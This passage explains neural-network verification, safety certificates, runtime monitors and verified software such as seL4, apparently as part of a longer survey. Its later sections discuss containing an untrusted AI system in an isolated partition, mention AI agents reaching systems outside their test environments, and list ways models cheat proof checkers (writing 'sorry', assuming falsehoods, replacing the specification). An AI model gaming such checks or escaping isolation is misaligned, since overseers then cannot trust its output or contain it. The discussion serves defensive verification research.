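Each split replaces one problem with two, so in the worst case the number of parts doubles every time. Halving each of the five ACAS Xu inputs once gives 2⁵ = 32 parts. A network that takes colour images of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving each of them once gives about 10⁹²⁵ parts. Tools usually need far fewer parts because they stop splitting a part once they have settled it, but nobody can guarantee this in advance.

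Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is hard in general, by showing that ReLU networks can represent logical formulas. Take the condition "*a* or *b* or not *c*", with 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU can check it:

> 1 − relu(1 − *a* − *b* − (1 − *c*))

This output equals 1 if at least one of the three parts is true, and 0 if all are false. A formula of *n* such conditions has a solution exactly when the sum of their outputs can reach *n*. A few extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. So a method that quickly verified every ReLU network would also quickly determine whether any formula of this type has a solution. That problem is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe no fast method for it exists.

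Deciding whether a counterexample exists is therefore NP-complete too. Running the network once is enough to check a proposed counterexample, but a proof that none exists may have to cover an enormous number of cases.

This result is about the worst case, and many networks are much easier to verify. The difficulty also depends on how a network computes its function, not just on the function itself. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called ReluSplitter that rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but is harder to verify. Developers can also use this dependence to their advantage by training networks that are easier to verify.

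### Where the tools stand

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which verification tools run on the same problems with equally expensive hardware. Its version of the ACAS Xu problem has 186 cases, each with a limit of 116 seconds. In 2017, Reluplex took 50 hours on one of the properties tested in these cases. The problem is now so standard that the software company MathWorks provides a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, with its 2026 release.

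Seven tools completed the 2025 competition. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on this combination. In the main track, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 cases, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for the other 1,082. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next round for July 2026.

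The networks in the 2025 competition varied greatly in size:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Typical property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | Every point in a given region gets the same label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The network doesn't choose a given advisory |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Small changes to the pixels don't change the label |
| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | The same |
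| VGGNet-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to between one pixel value and all of them don't change the label |

The organisers set these problems, and the tools don't solve all of them. VGGNet-16 has slightly more parameters than the language model Somani studied, but a property about one pixel value leaves nearly all of the network's input fixed. The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a tool can prove.

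The sentence classifier is meant to recognise medical questions or questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only what the classifier does with those numbers. The proof doesn't apply if a patient's wording produces numbers outside the verified region.

Transformers are still difficult to verify. The ReLU methods rely on each unit having two linear cases, but a transformer's attention mechanism multiplies values together and uses exponentials, which tools can bound less tightly. The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers, and their designers replaced a normalisation step to make them easier to verify. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and a proof that a network keeps its label after a small change is of limited use if the label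 was already wrong.

Verifying policies with memory is another open problem. A *recurrent* network carries a hidden state from one step to the next, so its choice depends on all its inputs so far. A verifier has to cover every hidden state that a real history could produce, and nobody has a practical way to describe that set exactly. If the verifier includes too many states, it raises false alarms about situations that can't occur. Marzari and colleagues list recurrent policies and transformers among the main open challenges, and the policy benchmarks in their comparison use only simple ReLU networks without memory.

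### Approximate answers and wrong ones

Marzari and colleagues classify methods by whether they give proofs or probabilities, how strong the guarantee is, and whether they cover one decision ("step-wise") or a whole trajectory ("multi-step"). They consider the step-wise tools the most mature. Some of these tools bound the probability of an unsafe choice instead of ruling it out. Others try to find every input that leads to one, which would help engineers decide where to retrain a policy or when a backup controller should take over.

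Finding all the unsafe inputs is even harder than finding one. On VCAS, a related collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method called PREMAP found 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds, and a sampling method found 90.5% in 0.3 seconds with a small error. The faster methods are useful for finding faults, but they can't certify the remaining inputs as safe, because those inputs include the part of the unsafe region that the methods missed, which was 9.2% for PREMAP.

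Even tools that are meant to be exact can give wrong answers. VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. In 2025, the organisers counted 55 answers from SobolBox as incorrect or unsupported, and seven from two other tools combined. SobolBox relies on sampling and doesn't claim to be sound.

Those numbers depend on how strictly the organisers check the counterexamples. Computers differ slightly in how they round, so an input can break a requirement on one machine and satisfy it on another. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth, they accepted more counterexamples, and the number of incorrect or unsupported answers rose to 437 for SobolBox and 58 for four other tools. The winner had none under either rule.

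A proof about the network as a mathematical function doesn't automatically cover the program that runs on the aircraft's computer, because that program uses rounded arithmetic. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues could not guarantee that its answers were sound. One remedy is to prove a slightly stricter requirement than necessary, so that small rounding errors can't cause a violation of the original one. Another is for the verification tool to write out a proof that a simple, separate program can check. Kaulen and colleagues would like future competitions to require such proofs.

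### From one decision to a whole flight

The head-on property shows that a correct proof about one decision may establish little about safety. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never choose "clear of conflict" when the intruder is almost straight ahead, approaching, and 1,500 to 1,800 feet away. At the speeds in the property, the gap closes by at least 1,900 feet per second, so the aircraft are less than a second apart. A strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. If both are at the same altitude, the turn comes far too late. The property also doesn't specify which way the aircraft should turn.

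Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked the larger question of whether the aircraft can collide while following the networks' advice. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys each advisory at once, and the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. A near collision means the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart.

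They worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all the near-collision states into small groups by position, speed, heading and previous advisory. The first attempt used about 1.27 million groups.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Keep only those earlier states in which the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
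4. Repeat until no earlier states are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

If every group runs out of earlier states, no flight that starts outside the system's range can end in a near collision. If any group reaches the edge of the range, reversing the steps gives a flight that ends in a near collision.

To make step 3 manageable, Bak and Tran rounded the networks' inputs to a grid, so they could run a network on each grid point. The system they analysed therefore differed slightly from the original. Whenever they found a collision, they replayed it with the original networks, and if it didn't occur there, they made the grid finer.

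They found real collisions within a minute. In one, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft. The networks advise a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft is too slow to get away. In another, the intruder comes from behind, and the two would miss each other without the system because the aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path. The networks then advise a turn that takes the aircraft back into that path, causing a collision.

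A collision-avoidance system can reduce the total number of collisions while still causing a few that would not have happened without it. Engineers often evaluate such systems by comparing how many collisions occur with and without them in many simulations, which can hide the collisions the system causes.

One of the other collisions may have been caused by the way the intruder's direction is represented. A few seconds before the collision, the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, and the angle that gives its direction jumps from −π to π. Both values represent the same direction, but they are very different inputs to the network, and its advice changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. A proof that small changes in the inputs don't affect the advice would not cover this case, because the angle changes by the largest possible amount.

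Simulation would have found some of these problems, but not reliably. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 near collisions. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. An engineer who ran one batch with no near collisions could correctly use the 3/*n* rule to put their rate below two in a million, but would not learn that the networks sometimes cause them.

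The results concern an early prototype of the compressed networks, so they don't show that the original lookup table has the same faults.

Bak and Tran did prove that the version with rounded inputs has no near collisions if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million groups of states. It applies to a real aircraft only if the aircraft's computer rounds the inputs in the same way. It also checks the aircraft's positions only once a second, so two aircraft that approach each other at 2,000 feet per second can enter and leave the 500-foot zone between checks. Bak and Tran point out that known methods could cover the time between checks by enlarging the sets of states.

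## Certificates for whole trajectories of a controlled system

Bak and Tran needed 3.7 million groups of states to prove that one version of the collision-avoidance system has no near collisions in a certain speed range. Control engineers often use a more compact closed-loop proof. They look for a *certificate*, a function that assigns a number to every state, and check how that number changes over a single step. If it changes in the right way from every relevant state, it does so at every step of every trajectory, so engineers don't have to trace the trajectories.

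The energy of a weight on a spring can serve as a certificate, since one line of algebra about the energy's rate of change limits the weight's position forever. Certificates are useful over long periods because their condition covers only one step, so looking further ahead adds no error. Marzari and colleagues point out that methods that calculate every state a policy could reach become more conservative the further ahead they look.

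### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A *Lyapunov function* proves that a system settles into a particular state. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes it as a sort of energy store. The function has its minimum, usually zero, only at the resting state and decreases along every trajectory that starts nearby.

Suppose the hospital robot is *x* metres from the centre line of a corridor and steers so that *x* changes at a rate of −*x* per second. Let *V* = *x*². Its rate of change is 2*x* × (−*x*) = −2*x*², which is negative everywhere except on the centre line, so the robot returns to that line. Computer scientists use a similar device, a *ranking function*, to prove that a program finishes. It can be a whole number that falls at every step of the program and can't go below zero, so the program can't run forever.

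A *barrier function* proves that a system never enters an unsafe state. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give three conditions for a barrier function *B*:

> *B* ≥ 0 in every initial state
>
> *B* < 0 in every unsafe state
>
> d*B*/d*t* ≥ −α(*B*) wherever *B* ≥ 0

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The third condition lets *B* fall, but only slowly when it is close to zero. If α(*B*) = *B*, for instance, *B* can't fall below its starting value times e^(−*t*), so it never becomes negative and the system stays safe.

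The robot's distance *d* from a wall is not a barrier function, because it takes no account of the robot's speed. A better candidate subtracts the stopping distance:

> *B* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*)

While the robot brakes, *d* falls at rate *v* and the stopping distance shrinks at the same rate, so *B* stays constant. If *B* starts at zero or above, the robot stops before the wall. With *a* = 1 metre per second squared, a robot 1 metre from the wall has *B* = −1 at 2 metres per second and *B* = 0.5 at 1 metre per second.

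A proof that a robot *can* stay safe does not show that its policy will brake in time. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, distinguish between a *control-invariant* set of states, which the system can stay in under some choice of actions, and a *forward-invariant* set, which it never leaves under its actual policy. Proving that a particular policy is safe requires a forward-invariant set.

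Their tutorial also covers *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, which finds the largest possible safe set. Let *l*(*x*) be the distance from state *x* to the nearest failure, with negative values for failures. The safety value of a starting state is

> the maximum, over all ways of controlling the system, of the minimum of *l* along the trajectory

If this value is negative, no controller can prevent a failure. The robot's best control is to brake immediately, and its smallest distance from the wall is then *d* − *v*²/(2*a*). The safety value therefore equals *B*, and no other barrier function can certify more states. Most systems have no such formula. Wang and colleagues recommend calculating the value numerically when the state has few dimensions and the equations of motion are known, and using learned approximations when the state has many dimensions.

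### Supermartingales and a random walk

Wheels slip and sensors are noisy, so a guarantee often has to be probabilistic. A *supermartingale* is a random quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value, like a gambler's money in a casino. A supermartingale certificate is a function of the system's state whose value is a supermartingale as the system runs.

Let *n* be the robot's backlog of deliveries. At each step it falls by 1 with probability 2/3 and rises by 1 with probability 1/3. The shift ends safely if the backlog reaches 0, and the system fails if it reaches 10. Take *V*(*n*) = 2^(*n*−10), which halves when *n* falls and doubles when *n* rises. Its expected next value is

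> ⅔ × *V*(*n*)/2 + ⅓ × 2*V*(*n*) = *V*(*n*)

So *V* does not grow on average. Let *p* be the probability of ever reaching 10 from a backlog of 3. At 10, *V* equals 1, and it is never negative, so its average final value is at least *p*. That average can't exceed the starting value, and therefore

> *p* ≤ *V*(3) = 2^(−7) ≈ 0.0078

The exact probability is 7/1023, or about 0.0068. The bound is slightly too high because *V* is 2^(−10), rather than 0, when the shift ends safely. The function (2^*n* − 1)/1023 is 0 there and gives the exact probability. The function *n*/10 also falls on average, but it only proves that the risk is at most 0.3. All three proofs are correct, so a weak bound may be due to the certificate rather than the system.

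The simpler function does prove something that *V* can't. Since *n* falls by a third per step on average, a shift that starts at 3 lasts at most nine steps on average. *V* stays level on average, so by itself it doesn't rule out a backlog that goes up and down forever. To prove that a system reaches its target *and* avoids failure, a certificate needs a strict decrease. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, use these conditions for a function *V* that is never negative:

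> *V* ≤ 1 in every initial state
>
> *V* ≥ 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state
>
> E[next *V*] ≤ *V* − ε for some fixed ε > 0, outside the target, wherever *V* < 1/(1 − ρ)

With probability at least ρ, the system then reaches its target without first entering an unsafe state. It can become unsafe only if *V* rises from at most 1 to at least 1/(1 − ρ), and the probability of this is at most 1 − ρ, by the same argument as for the backlog. If ρ = 0.99, for example, *V* has to reach 100, which happens at most once in 100 runs on average.

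The proof depends on the transition probabilities. If the backlog actually rises with probability 0.4, the expected next value of *V* is 0.6 × *V*/2 + 0.4 × 2*V* = 1.1*V*. The certificate is then invalid because *V* increases on average. The true risk from a backlog of 3 is about 0.042, more than five times the proved bound. The function 1.5^(*n*−10) is a valid certificate for the new probabilities and gives a bound of about 0.059, but an engineer would have to know about the change to use it.

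### Learning a certificate

Nobody can guess a formula like 2^(*n*−10) for most neural policies, so researchers train a second network to be the certificate. Badings and colleagues use a loop of training and checking:

1. Start with a policy from ordinary reinforcement learning and an untrained certificate network.
2. A *learner* trains the certificate to meet the conditions at a sample of states, and adjusts the policy to make this easier.
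3. A *verifier* divides the whole state space into cells and tries to prove the conditions for each.
4. If a cell fails only because the verifier's bounds are too loose, the verifier splits it into smaller cells. If the verifier finds a definite violation, it returns the failing states to the learner as counterexamples, and training resumes.
5. The loop ends when every cell passes.

Only the verifier has to be sound. The learner can use any method, because the verifier will reject a bad certificate. If the loop never ends, we can't tell whether the policy is unsafe or the learner failed to find a certificate for a safe one. If it ends, the guarantee applies to the adjusted policy, not the original.

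To cover a cell, the verifier calculates the expected decrease at the centre and allows for the most it could shrink between there and the edge. It calculates this allowance from a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how fast a function can change. If the limit is 10 and no point in the cell is more than 0.01 from the centre, the decrease at the centre has to exceed 0.1. A steep certificate therefore needs smaller cells. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as it does when a verifier splits a network's inputs.

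High probabilities make certificates steep. For ρ = 99.9999%, *V* has to climb from at most 1 in the initial states to at least a million in the unsafe ones. Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of *V*, which only has to climb from 0 to about 13.8. The backlog example shows why this helps: 2^(*n*−10) is a steep curve, but its logarithm is a straight line. The decrease condition for the new network *L* becomes

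> log E[exp(next *L*)] ≤ *L* − ε

This is harder to satisfy than a decrease in the ordinary average of *L*, but they found that the benefit of the smaller range outweighed this difficulty. They also calculated tighter Lipschitz constants. On a pendulum task, the loop without either improvement took 721 seconds to prove a probability of 80% and could not reliably prove 90% within half an hour. The improved version proved 99.9999% in 137 seconds.

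*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate verifier. Its method calculates bounds for every cell during training and adds up the worst violations. When the total reaches zero, the certificate is valid everywhere. The method splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbours that pass easily, to keep the number of cells down. It was used to certify existing controllers and to train new ones together with their certificates.

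| System | State dimensions | Proved probability of reaching the target safely | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (Badings and colleagues) | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 seconds |
| Triple integrator, a chain of position, speed and acceleration (Badings and colleagues) | 3 | 99.9999% | 454 seconds |
| XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, from near-hover to forward flight (Kong and colleagues) | 3 | 95% | 23 hours |
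| Geometric Brownian motion (Kong and colleagues) | 4 | 95% | 71 minutes |
| Geometric Brownian motion (Kong and colleagues) | 5 | 95% | 32 hours |

The two groups' running times aren't directly comparable, because Badings and colleagues model time in steps and Kong and colleagues model it continuously. In Kong and colleagues' results, adding one dimension multiplied the running time by 27. Geometric Brownian motion, in which the size of the random disturbance depends on the state, is also a convenient test case, since researchers can add dimensions without changing its structure. Badings and colleagues also tried a four-dimensional system and proved 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs.

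The aircraft is the most realistic system in the table. A 95% guarantee still allows one failed transition in 20, which no airline would accept. The controller reached its target in every simulated flight, so the true probability of success may be much higher than the proved one.

### Sampling states instead of covering them

Kong and colleagues also have a method that scales to ten dimensions, because it checks the conditions only at randomly chosen states. It first trains the certificate network in the ordinary way. Then it adjusts only the last layer, so that every sampled state meets the conditions and the probability bound is as high as possible. If the last layer has *k* parameters and the number of samples is at least

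> 2(ln(1/δ) + *k*)/ε

then, with confidence 1 − δ, the conditions fail on at most a fraction ε of states, measured by the distribution from which the samples came. The formula doesn't contain the number of state dimensions. With *k* = 44 and δ = one in a billion, for example, a million samples make ε about 0.00013.

For the ten-dimensional version of geometric Brownian motion, this took 94 seconds and gave a probability of 99.9994%. But that probability holds only if the certificate is also valid in the small unchecked region, and Kong and colleagues do not guarantee that it is.

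Even a tiny region where the certificate fails can matter a great deal. In a room of 100 square metres, a patch 10 centimetres square is 0.01% of the floor, but if it lies in the middle of the only doorway, the robot may cross it on every trip. The certificate's value could jump at each crossing, and the proof would give no information about the risk.

The sampled result therefore involves three probabilities. One is the chance that a run goes wrong because of random disturbances. Another, ε, is the share of states where the certificate may fail. The third, δ, is the chance that the sample was so unrepresentative that the limit on ε is wrong. A worst-case proof leaves only the first, because its verifier covers every state in the model. Making ε and δ smaller doesn't turn a sampled result into a worst-case one unless somebody also proves that trajectories rarely enter the unchecked region,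 or that entering it is harmless.

### Replacing unsafe actions

A certificate can also protect a system whose policy nobody has verified. Wang and colleagues describe a *safety filter* with three parts. A fallback policy can keep the system in a safe set, a monitor checks whether the main policy's proposed action would also keep it there, and an intervention rule replaces the action if it would not. By induction, the system never leaves the safe set, because it starts there and each accepted or replacement action keeps it there.

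The robot's safe set is every state with *B* ≥ 0, and its fallback is to brake. Suppose it is 1 metre from the wall, moves at 1.4 metres per second and decides every 0.1 seconds. It needs 0.98 metres to stop, so *B* is 0.02. If it kept its speed until the next decision, it would be 0.86 metres from the wall, too close to stop. The filter therefore brakes now, whatever the network proposes.

As with a gatekeeper, developers can retrain the network without repeating the proof. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the system will complete its task. For example, if the network keeps proposing to drive a robot into a wall, the robot will stay stopped in front of the wall indefinitely.

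Filters that switch to the fallback only at the edge of the safe set interfere as little as possible, but they can make the robot jerk as it switches back and forth between its two policies. Another type of filter selects the action closest to the proposed one that still satisfies the barrier condition, so the robot would slow down gradually as it approached the wall.

Engineers also use the term *shield* for a device that rejects or replaces actions that violate a formal safety specification. Marzari and colleagues report that shields in reinforcement learning have mostly worked in small, discrete settings, where a computer can list the states and work out which actions are safe in each. More recent designs extend shields to continuous states and actions. For a large system, somebody still has to find a safe set and a fallback that works from everywhere in it. If a network learns the safe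 set, that network needs verification too.

### Checking a certificate during operation

Checking the certificate only for the states the system is about to enter can reduce that work. Henzinger and colleagues observe that a trajectory visits a negligible part of a high-dimensional state space, so ordinary verification spends most of its effort on states the system never enters. A grid with 100 points per dimension has 10 billion points in five dimensions, while a path may need only a few hundred.

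The monitor observes the system every *s* seconds. Each time, it calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach within a certain period, and a verifier checks the certificate's conditions throughout that region. To give a warning at least *h* seconds before the system leaves the verified region, the calculation has to cover the next 2*s* + *h* seconds, and each check has to finish in less than *s* seconds. For a robot that needs 2 seconds to stop and checks its position every 0.1 seconds, the calculation has to cover 2.2 seconds. If the robot moves at up to 2 metres per second, the verifier has to check everything within 4.4 metres.

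The theorem assumes that the calculated region contains all the states the system could reach, and that the verifier is exact within it. A nurse who pushes the robot can break the first assumption. The approach also gives up the advance guarantee. A fully verified robot is known to be safe in the model before a customer buys it, but a robot with this monitor may have to stop halfway down a corridor when the monitor detects that its certificate doesn't hold. Stopping is acceptable for a delivery robot, but an aircraft has no comparable way to stop and wait.

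### A wrapper that guarantees arrival

Filters prevent failures but do not ensure that the system achieves anything. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) combines a learned policy that usually performs well with a slower fallback policy that provably reaches a goal. The combination is also guaranteed to reach the goal.

Reinforcement learning often produces a *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward the policy will earn from each state. The wrapper remembers the critic's value at the start and then applies this rule at each step:

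1. If the system is already at its goal, use the fallback.
2. Otherwise, if the critic's estimate exceeds the remembered value by at least a fixed amount ν, use the learned policy and remember the new estimate.
3. Otherwise, use the learned policy with a small probability that shrinks over time, and the fallback the rest of the time.

The theorem mainly assumes that the critic's estimates have an upper limit, which a developer can impose by clipping them, and that the fallback reaches the goal from *every* state with probability at least 1 − ε. The wrapped system then also reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε, meaning that its distance from the goal shrinks to zero in the long run.

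The proof works because the learned policy gets only finitely many turns. If the critic starts at −100 and can't exceed 0, and ν is 1, the remembered value can rise at most 100 times. The number of random turns is also finite, because the rule requires their probabilities to have a finite sum. For instance, if the probability at step *t* is 0.99^*t*, there are at most 100 random turns on average. After the learned policy's last turn, the fallback stays in control and takes the system to the goal from wherever it is.

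The critic can be badly wrong without affecting the guarantee, and the wrapper needs no model of the dynamics while it runs. In four simulated tasks, including a pendulum and an underwater vehicle, Malaniya and colleagues found that the wrapper could perform well while reaching the goal in every observed run.

The assumption about the fallback is the difficult one, because no fallback can get the robot to the ward once the learned policy has driven it down a staircase. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the irreversible mistakes that Kosoy calls traps. It also allows collisions on the way, and Malaniya and colleagues state that the wrapper doesn't detect or prevent constraint violations. A second theorem bounds how far the system strays and how long it takes, but it needs stronger assumptions about the fallback and the critic, including that the fallback approaches the goal at a known rate.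 A hospital would also need a safety filter, and would have to prove that the filter doesn't stop the fallback from reaching the goal.

### Unknown and changing dynamics

Most of these proofs need a model of how the system moves. Abate distinguishes white-box models, which are fully known, from grey-box models with uncertain parameters and black-box components that engineers can study only through their inputs and outputs. Kong and colleagues' sampling method is white-box because, although it samples states, it calculates the certificate's expected change from known equations. For black-box systems, Wang and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to learn the safety value.

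With a grey-box model, a certificate can sometimes cover the whole range of uncertainty. Suppose an engineer doesn't know the chance that the backlog rises at each step, but has recorded 333 rises in 1,000 steps. A standard 95% confidence interval for the chance runs from about 0.30 to 0.36. The function 1.75^(*n*−10) is a valid certificate at the top of that range and for every smaller chance, since fewer rises make its expected value fall faster. From a backlog of 3, it gives a risk of at most 2%, compared with 0.8% if the chance were known to be 1/3. The 2% bound holds for every chance in the interval, but the true chance could lie outside it.

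The calculation also assumes that the chance is the same at every backlog. If it isn't, the engineer needs data from each backlog, and will have the least for the high ones, where the danger is greatest. In 1,000 steps of shifts that start at 3, the backlog would be at 9 only about twice, so the engineer could easily miss a tendency for the robot to work more slowly when the backlog is high.

Operating conditions can also change after deployment. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that looks for evidence that a certificate is no longer valid. The monitor makes imaginary bets that the certificate's value will rise by more than its conditions allow. If the certificate is valid, these bets can't make money on average, so the monitor's wealth is itself a supermartingale. A valid certificate therefore has at most a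 1% chance of ever triggering a false alarm if the monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and raises the alarm at 100, however long it runs.

In the backlog example, the monitor could stake a tenth of its money on each step, losing the stake when *n* falls and winning twice the stake when *n* rises. At the assumed chance of 1/3, it breaks even on average. At 0.4, its money grows by about 1% per step and typically takes about 470 steps to reach 100. That is about 37 shifts, and at a risk of 0.042 per shift, the chance that at least one shift fails in that time is roughly 80%. Giacobbe and colleagues guarantee only the rate of false alarms. They measure how quickly the monitor detects a real problem in experiments, where giving more weight to recent observations and nearby states helped.

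An alarm doesn't necessarily mean danger, either. In one of their examples, a robot moves towards a target in steps of 0.01, but with probability 1/4 it slips backwards by the same distance instead. Its certificate requires an average advance of 0.005 per step. If a slope raises the probability of slipping to 0.35 at its steepest point, the average advance there falls to 0.003. The certificate is then no longer valid, but the robot still reaches the target. If the slope raises the probability to 1 at that point, the robot never gets past it.

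## Verified software around an AI system

A certificate for a moving machine depends on a model of its surroundings, and a slope or a heavier load can make that model wrong. Ordinary software is easier to model because its code determines what it does. Some researchers therefore want to verify the software that runs an AI system, isolates it or checks its output, without verifying the AI system itself. In 2026, AI agents reached systems outside their test environments, which made isolation a practical concern.

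### The seL4 kernel

The kernel of an operating system controls the computer's memory and what every other program may do, so an attacker who takes over the kernel controls the whole computer. A *microkernel* contains only the functions that must run with full privileges, which leaves less code to verify. seL4 is a microkernel of about 10,000 lines of C. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4's developers needed two person-years to design and write it and 11 more to prove it correct. The proof is about 480,000 lines long.

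The main theorem about seL4 is that its C code always does what its specification requires. This rules out whole classes of bugs, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Further proofs show that no program can change data without permission, and that an engineer can configure seL4 to divide a computer into partitions that don't interfere with each other. The developers also proved that the machine code behaves like the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that translated it.

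All of this assumes that the hardware works as described. An attack like Rowhammer, which flips bits in neighbouring memory cells, breaks that assumption. Fisher and colleagues also treat side channels as a separate problem. For example, a program might signal to another partition by keeping the processor busy at certain moments, without writing to its memory.

Tests of C compilers give some idea of how much such assumptions matter. CompCert is a compiler with a proof that its output behaves like the program it translates. In 2011, John Regehr's team reported 325 bugs that it had found in various C compilers using randomly generated programs. The team found bugs in the middle part of every other compiler but none in CompCert's, which was verified. CompCert's bugs were in a part that nobody had verified yet and in its model of the hardware, both of which the proof assumed were correct.

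### Attackers inside the helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Professional security testers had six weeks to break into several vehicles remotely, with full access to the source code. Before the researchers changed anything, the testers found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. They could connect to a quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator's commands and fly it themselves.

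The researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software and proved, among other things, that it discards any message without valid credentials. After another six weeks, the testers had not found a way in.

A later test is closer to the case of an untrusted AI system. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter and the quadcopter each ran seL4 with two partitions. One partition contained verified, security-critical code, and the other ran Linux with unverified camera software. The testers received administrator rights inside the Linux partition, so they could run any code they liked there. In six weeks, they failed to get out of the partition or disrupt either vehicle's operation. In one test, they attacked from the quadcopter's Linux partition during flight and destroyed the camera software, but all the functions needed for flight kept working.

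An AI system could take the place of the camera software. The result is encouraging because the researchers assumed the worst about that partition, so the protection didn't depend on the software inside it behaving well. Nothing escaped during the six-week test, but a more capable attacker might have succeeded. The proof of non-interference is stronger evidence, as long as its assumptions hold. The helicopter could also fly without its camera software, whereas a hospital that wants advice from an AI system has to let that advice out of the partition.

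### Programs from an untrusted author

Few organisations can afford 11 person-years of proof for 10,000 lines of code. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that there were fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods in the world. AI could do much of this work, even if nobody trusts it:

1. A person writes the specification.
2. The AI writes a program and a formal proof that the program meets the specification.
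3. A checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules.
4. The computer runs the program only if the checker accepts the proof.

If the AI makes a mistake or tries to sabotage the program, it can't produce a valid proof that the program meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposed hardware, which runs only proved code, relies on the same principle.

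The amount of software that people must trust depends on the language. Lean, a language for both programs and proofs, has a small kernel that checks every step, as Yao (2026) explains in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*. Dafny and Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) instead hand most of the proof work to an automatic solver. This makes proofs easier to produce, but the solver is a much larger program, and a bug could cause it to accept a false proof.

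The AI must also be unable to change what it has to prove. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to cheat. A model can write "sorry", which Lean treats as a placeholder for a missing proof, or tell Dafny to assume something false, from which anything follows. It can also replace the specification with one that is always true. Bursuc and colleagues therefore rejected such placeholders and assumptions, and prevented the models from editing the specification.

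### Success rates

Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI*, a November talk, that AI had written verified programs for 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These figures come from the paper by Bursuc and colleagues, which he co-authored, and count a task as solved if at least one of nine models solved it. The best single model solved 67.5% of tasks in Dafny, 30.9% in Rust and 17.9% in Lean. Most solutions need fewer than 100 lines of code.

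Tegmark also cited an improvement from 68% to 96% in about a year on the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct. The 96% combines the results of all the models, but the 68% is for one model. The best single model reached 89%, which is still a large improvement.

Yao, whose thesis Tegmark supervised, tested newer models on 423 of the Lean tasks. In a setup close to the original study's, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, compared with 22.5% for GPT-5 in that study. Yao then let GPT-5.4 reason before answering, search Lean's library of mathematics and build on its earlier attempts. Its success rate rose to 60.3% with up to ten calls to the model per task, and to 95.0% with up to 50. The original figures greatly understate what a model can do with more time and better tools.

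Models succeed less often on harder tasks. *AlgoVeri* (2026) tests them on classical algorithms. GPT-5.3 Codex solved 43% in Dafny and 12% each in Rust and Lean, while Gemini-3 Flash solved 40% in Dafny, 25% in Rust and 8% in Lean. Models did reasonably well on sorting but struggled with graph algorithms. They had at most 15 rounds to repair their answers, and this smaller budget may explain part of the difference from Yao's results.

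Real software also has many parts that depend on each other. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) distinguishes self-contained tasks from work inside an existing project, where a model has to use the project's definitions and repair unfinished proofs. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 43 whole repositories, rewritten in Lean, with an average of 63 specifications each. With 90 minutes for each repository, the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of all the specifications but completed only 27 repositories. Ten repositories were not completed by any agent.

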